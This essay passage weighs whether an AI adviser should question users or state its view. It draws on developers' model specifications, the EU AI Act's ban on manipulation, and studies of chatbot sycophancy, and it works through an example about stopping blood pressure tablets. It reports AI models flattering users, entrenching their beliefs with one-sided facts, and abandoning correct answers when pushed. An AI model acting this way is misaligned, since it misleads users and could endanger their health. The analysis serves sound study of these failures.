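The choice also depends on how likely the AI is to be right. Suppose that 60% of users would reach the right answer after good questioning. If the AI states its view instead, 80% of users adopt it, and the rest reach their own answers, which are right 60% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, 88% of users end up right (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6). With an AI that is right half the time, only 52% do. The two approaches do equally well when the AI is right 60% of the time, however many users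 adopt its view. So on accuracy alone, the AI should lead with its view when it is more likely to be right than the user would be after questioning. This ignores what users learn from working through a problem, but questioning by a chatbot has not yet been shown to have much lasting benefit there.

### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, came out in May 2024. Its default behaviours included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In OpenAI's example, the model would tell a user who believed the Earth was flat that scientists disagree and that it wasn't there to persuade them. The 2025 version replaced that default with a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the 2025 version as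 a commitment to intellectual freedom, with users free to explore and debate ideas.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, so the company reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and how uncertain it is. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

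These values don't settle whether to ask or argue, because a good explanation and a good question can both strengthen someone's ability to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully follow the document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

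Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to try to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it has probably slipped into manipulation. This test suits questions as well as arguments.

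Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that slightly influencing each of them could make opinion more uniform. By default, it should keep its opinions on divisive political subjects to itself, as most professionals do with the public. But Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone. Answering every mistaken claim with "What do you think?" would fail that standard.

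Both companies therefore allow a model to argue, as long as it is honest. They are more cautious about models with goals of their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity independently, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act regulates only the extreme cases. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but an AI system breaks the main rule only if all of these are true:

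- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision significantly harms someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

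Ordinary persuasion usually doesn't meet the first two conditions, because an AI that openly gives accurate reasons helps people make an informed decision. The Act's introductory text also says that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. The harm condition excludes many other cases. For example, an assistant that tricks someone into buying a cheap, useless supplement may break consumer law without breaching Article 5.

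A supplement company's assistant that deceived people into giving up their blood pressure medicine could well meet all four conditions. An honest adviser that only asked a patient unhelpful questions would not meet them, even if the patient came to harm. So the law does little to help developers choose between asking and arguing.

### When drawing out reasons turns into agreeing

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. It is a particular risk for an assistant that asks people for their reasons, because the assistant has to respond to each one. It may say "That makes sense" only to keep the user talking, but this sounds like agreement. After giving five reasons, the user may think the AI agreed with all of them.

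Lara and Deckers expected people to trust an assistant more if its language matched their personality and emotional state. That may be true, but it could also make the assistant worse at questioning people as Socrates did, since he was willing to annoy them.

Frantzi and colleagues used another AI to check their conversations for sycophancy, which they defined as protecting the user's opinion from any real challenge. They found it in 98% of conversations where the AI had no assigned side and in about 87% of the others. In sycophantic conversations, users felt more strongly that the AI agreed with them, enjoyed the conversation more and found the AI more persuasive. But sycophancy wasn't associated with how far their opinions moved (−0.05 on the 0 to 10 scale, p = 0.84).

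This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't affect opinions. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of it, and the plausible range for the association, about −0.5 to 0.4, includes effects as large as the one GPT-4o had with no assigned side. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random.

In 2025 Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and thought it was unbiased.

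Rathje and colleagues concluded that people enjoyed the chatbot because it validated them, and that their attitudes changed because it gave them one-sided facts. If they are right, an adviser that stopped flattering people but still gave them only facts that supported their side would be less pleasant to use and just as likely to entrench their beliefs.

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2026 that one-sided help can make people more confident even when it contains nothing false. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about numbers, with an AI supplying examples. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up" will grow more confident if they see only rising even numbers, although the rule may be "numbers going up". An ordinary AI made people about as overconfident, and about as unlikely to find the rule, as an AI told to be sycophantic. When the examples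 came at random from everything the rule allowed, five times as many people found it.

An adviser that starts by stating its view can also be sycophantic, because it may give way when the user objects. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight AI models answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenged each correct answer with a wrong one and each wrong answer with the correct one. The table shows how often the models switched to the challenger's answer.

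| Challenge | Overall | When the model had been right | When the model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| A full line of reasoning for C | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A formal request to assess answer C, without reasons | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |

A blunt assertion changed the models' answers more often than a full argument did. The two differed in more than tone, since the formal challenges included a reminder to consider the earlier analysis, and the models may have treated "The answer should be C" as an instruction. Newer models may also change correct answers less often. But users do make blunt assertions to assistants, and these models changed three-quarters of their correct answers when the researchers did so.

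A user who wins an argument like this learns very little about whether they are right. The likelihood ratio is 0.929 / 0.757, or about 1.23, so someone with a 10% chance of being right before the AI gave way has only a 12% chance afterwards, though they will probably feel much surer than that. Kim and Khashabi recommend checking an answer by starting a new session and asking the AI to compare both answers side by side, which made the models better at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

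### Three replies about blood pressure medicine

Suppose someone tells an AI adviser that they have taken blood pressure tablets for two years and plan to stop today and take magnesium instead. Their readings have been normal for months, so they don't think they need the tablets. The adviser could send any of these replies:

1. **Argue:** "Please don't stop. Your readings are probably normal because the tablets are working. On average, magnesium lowers the upper number by about 2 points, and a standard dose of one blood pressure drug lowers it by about 9. If your pressure goes back up, so does your risk of a stroke or heart attack. Stopping some of these drugs suddenly is also dangerous."
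2. **Ask only:** "What makes you want to stop? What do you think is keeping your readings normal? How would you know if the magnesium wasn't working?"
3. **State the view and evidence, then ask:** "I'd keep taking the tablets until you've talked to your doctor or pharmacist, because stopping some of them suddenly is dangerous. Your normal readings are probably the tablets working, and magnesium has a much smaller effect, about 2 points against 9. Which tablet is it, and what makes you want to stop? If it's side effects, a different drug or dose might help."

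Nobody has tested these replies against each other, so the last row of the table is a guess based on the experiments in earlier sections.

| | Argue | Ask only | State the view, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good, but general | Says nothing false, but leaves a mistake uncorrected | Good, and can become more specific |
| Safety | Warns at once | Gives no warning | Warns at once and suggests a safer next step |
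| Openness | Clear about its view | Hides a view that shaped the questions | Clear about its view |
| Likely effect | Persuades many, but may miss the real reason | Some see the mistake, while others rehearse their case | Probably about as persuasive, and more likely to find the real reason |

The questions in the second reply are good, and a user who considers them may realize that the tablets could be keeping their readings normal. But the user may also answer "the magnesium", or close the app and stop the tablets without answering. If users dropped out at the same rate as in the chatbot groups of the HPV vaccine trial, about 11 in every 100 would leave without getting the warning.

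When the adviser asks "What do you think is keeping your readings normal?", it already has a likely answer and is leading the user to it. But it asks "Which tablet is it?" to get information it needs, because the danger of stopping suddenly depends on the drug. It also needs to know the user's reason for stopping. If the tablets make them dizzy, facts about magnesium don't address that reason, and an adviser that gave the first reply would never learn it.

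The user might then object that the magnesium must be working, because they started it a month ago and their readings have stayed normal. A sycophantic adviser would agree that they know their own body best. A better one would take the idea seriously without endorsing it. It would explain that the user can't tell which is responsible from readings taken while using both, and that a doctor could test the idea by lowering the dose while the user measures their blood pressure at home.

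### A proposed rule and an objection to it

The third reply works best here, but it wouldn't suit every conversation. The following rule is a proposal that no experiment has tested as a whole.

| Situation | What the adviser does first |
|---|---|
| Delay or a mistake could cause serious harm | Gives the warning, whatever the user asked for |
| The question is factual and the evidence is strong | Gives the answer, the main evidence and how sure it is, then asks about the user's reasons |
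| The question is factual and the evidence is weak | Admits that the evidence is weak, and asks what the user knows and needs to decide |
| The question is about values | Asks what matters to the user, adds any facts they lack, and gives an opinion only on request |

The user can choose a different approach in every row except the top one. Someone who wants to practise reasoning about a factual question can ask the adviser to reply only with questions, and someone who wants a quick answer doesn't have to explain themselves first.

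If the user in the example says, "Don't lecture me, just ask me questions," the adviser should still give the warning in a sentence, then ask questions. If the choice is instead between two drugs that would work equally well, but one causes a cough and the other means more trips to the bathroom, the adviser should start by asking which side effect the user minds less, because the choice depends on that.

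The adviser should also be less sure if the user is 82, takes two blood pressure drugs, and has a doctor who suggested dropping one. OPTIMISE, a 2020 British trial, tested dropping one drug in people aged 80 and over whose doctors thought they might benefit from taking less medicine. After 12 weeks, 86% of those who had dropped a drug had acceptable blood pressure, compared with 88% of those who had not. An adviser that always argued against stopping a drug would give this user bad advice.

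The question can also shift from facts to values during a conversation. The user may accept everything the adviser says about strokes and still prefer to stop, because the tablets leave them too tired to look after their grandchildren. The adviser can mention other drugs and urge the user to see a doctor before stopping. But once the user clearly understands the risk, repeating the statistics would be nagging.

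The strongest objection to the rule is that the AI applying it must judge whether a question is factual, how strong the evidence is and what counts as serious harm, and it can be biased in each judgment. It could present its developer's opinion as settled fact and repeat the mistake in millions of conversations. Many questions also mix facts and values. Whether feminism has gone too far sounds like a question about values, but GPT-4o brought in outside facts or examples in 73% of the conversations where it had no side to defend. A simpler rule, such as always asking first, would sometimes give worse results, but outsiders could easily check whether an AI was following it.

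The adviser could partly meet this objection by telling users how it has classified their question, so that they can disagree. It could say, "I'm treating this as a medical question with a fairly clear answer." But the models that Kim and Khashabi tested would often have dropped a correct classification as soon as a user insisted it was wrong. The person with the magnesium could say that stopping the tablets is a personal choice, and the adviser might stop mentioning strokes. Training a model to stand firm would prevent this, but could also make it harder for users to correct the model when they are right.
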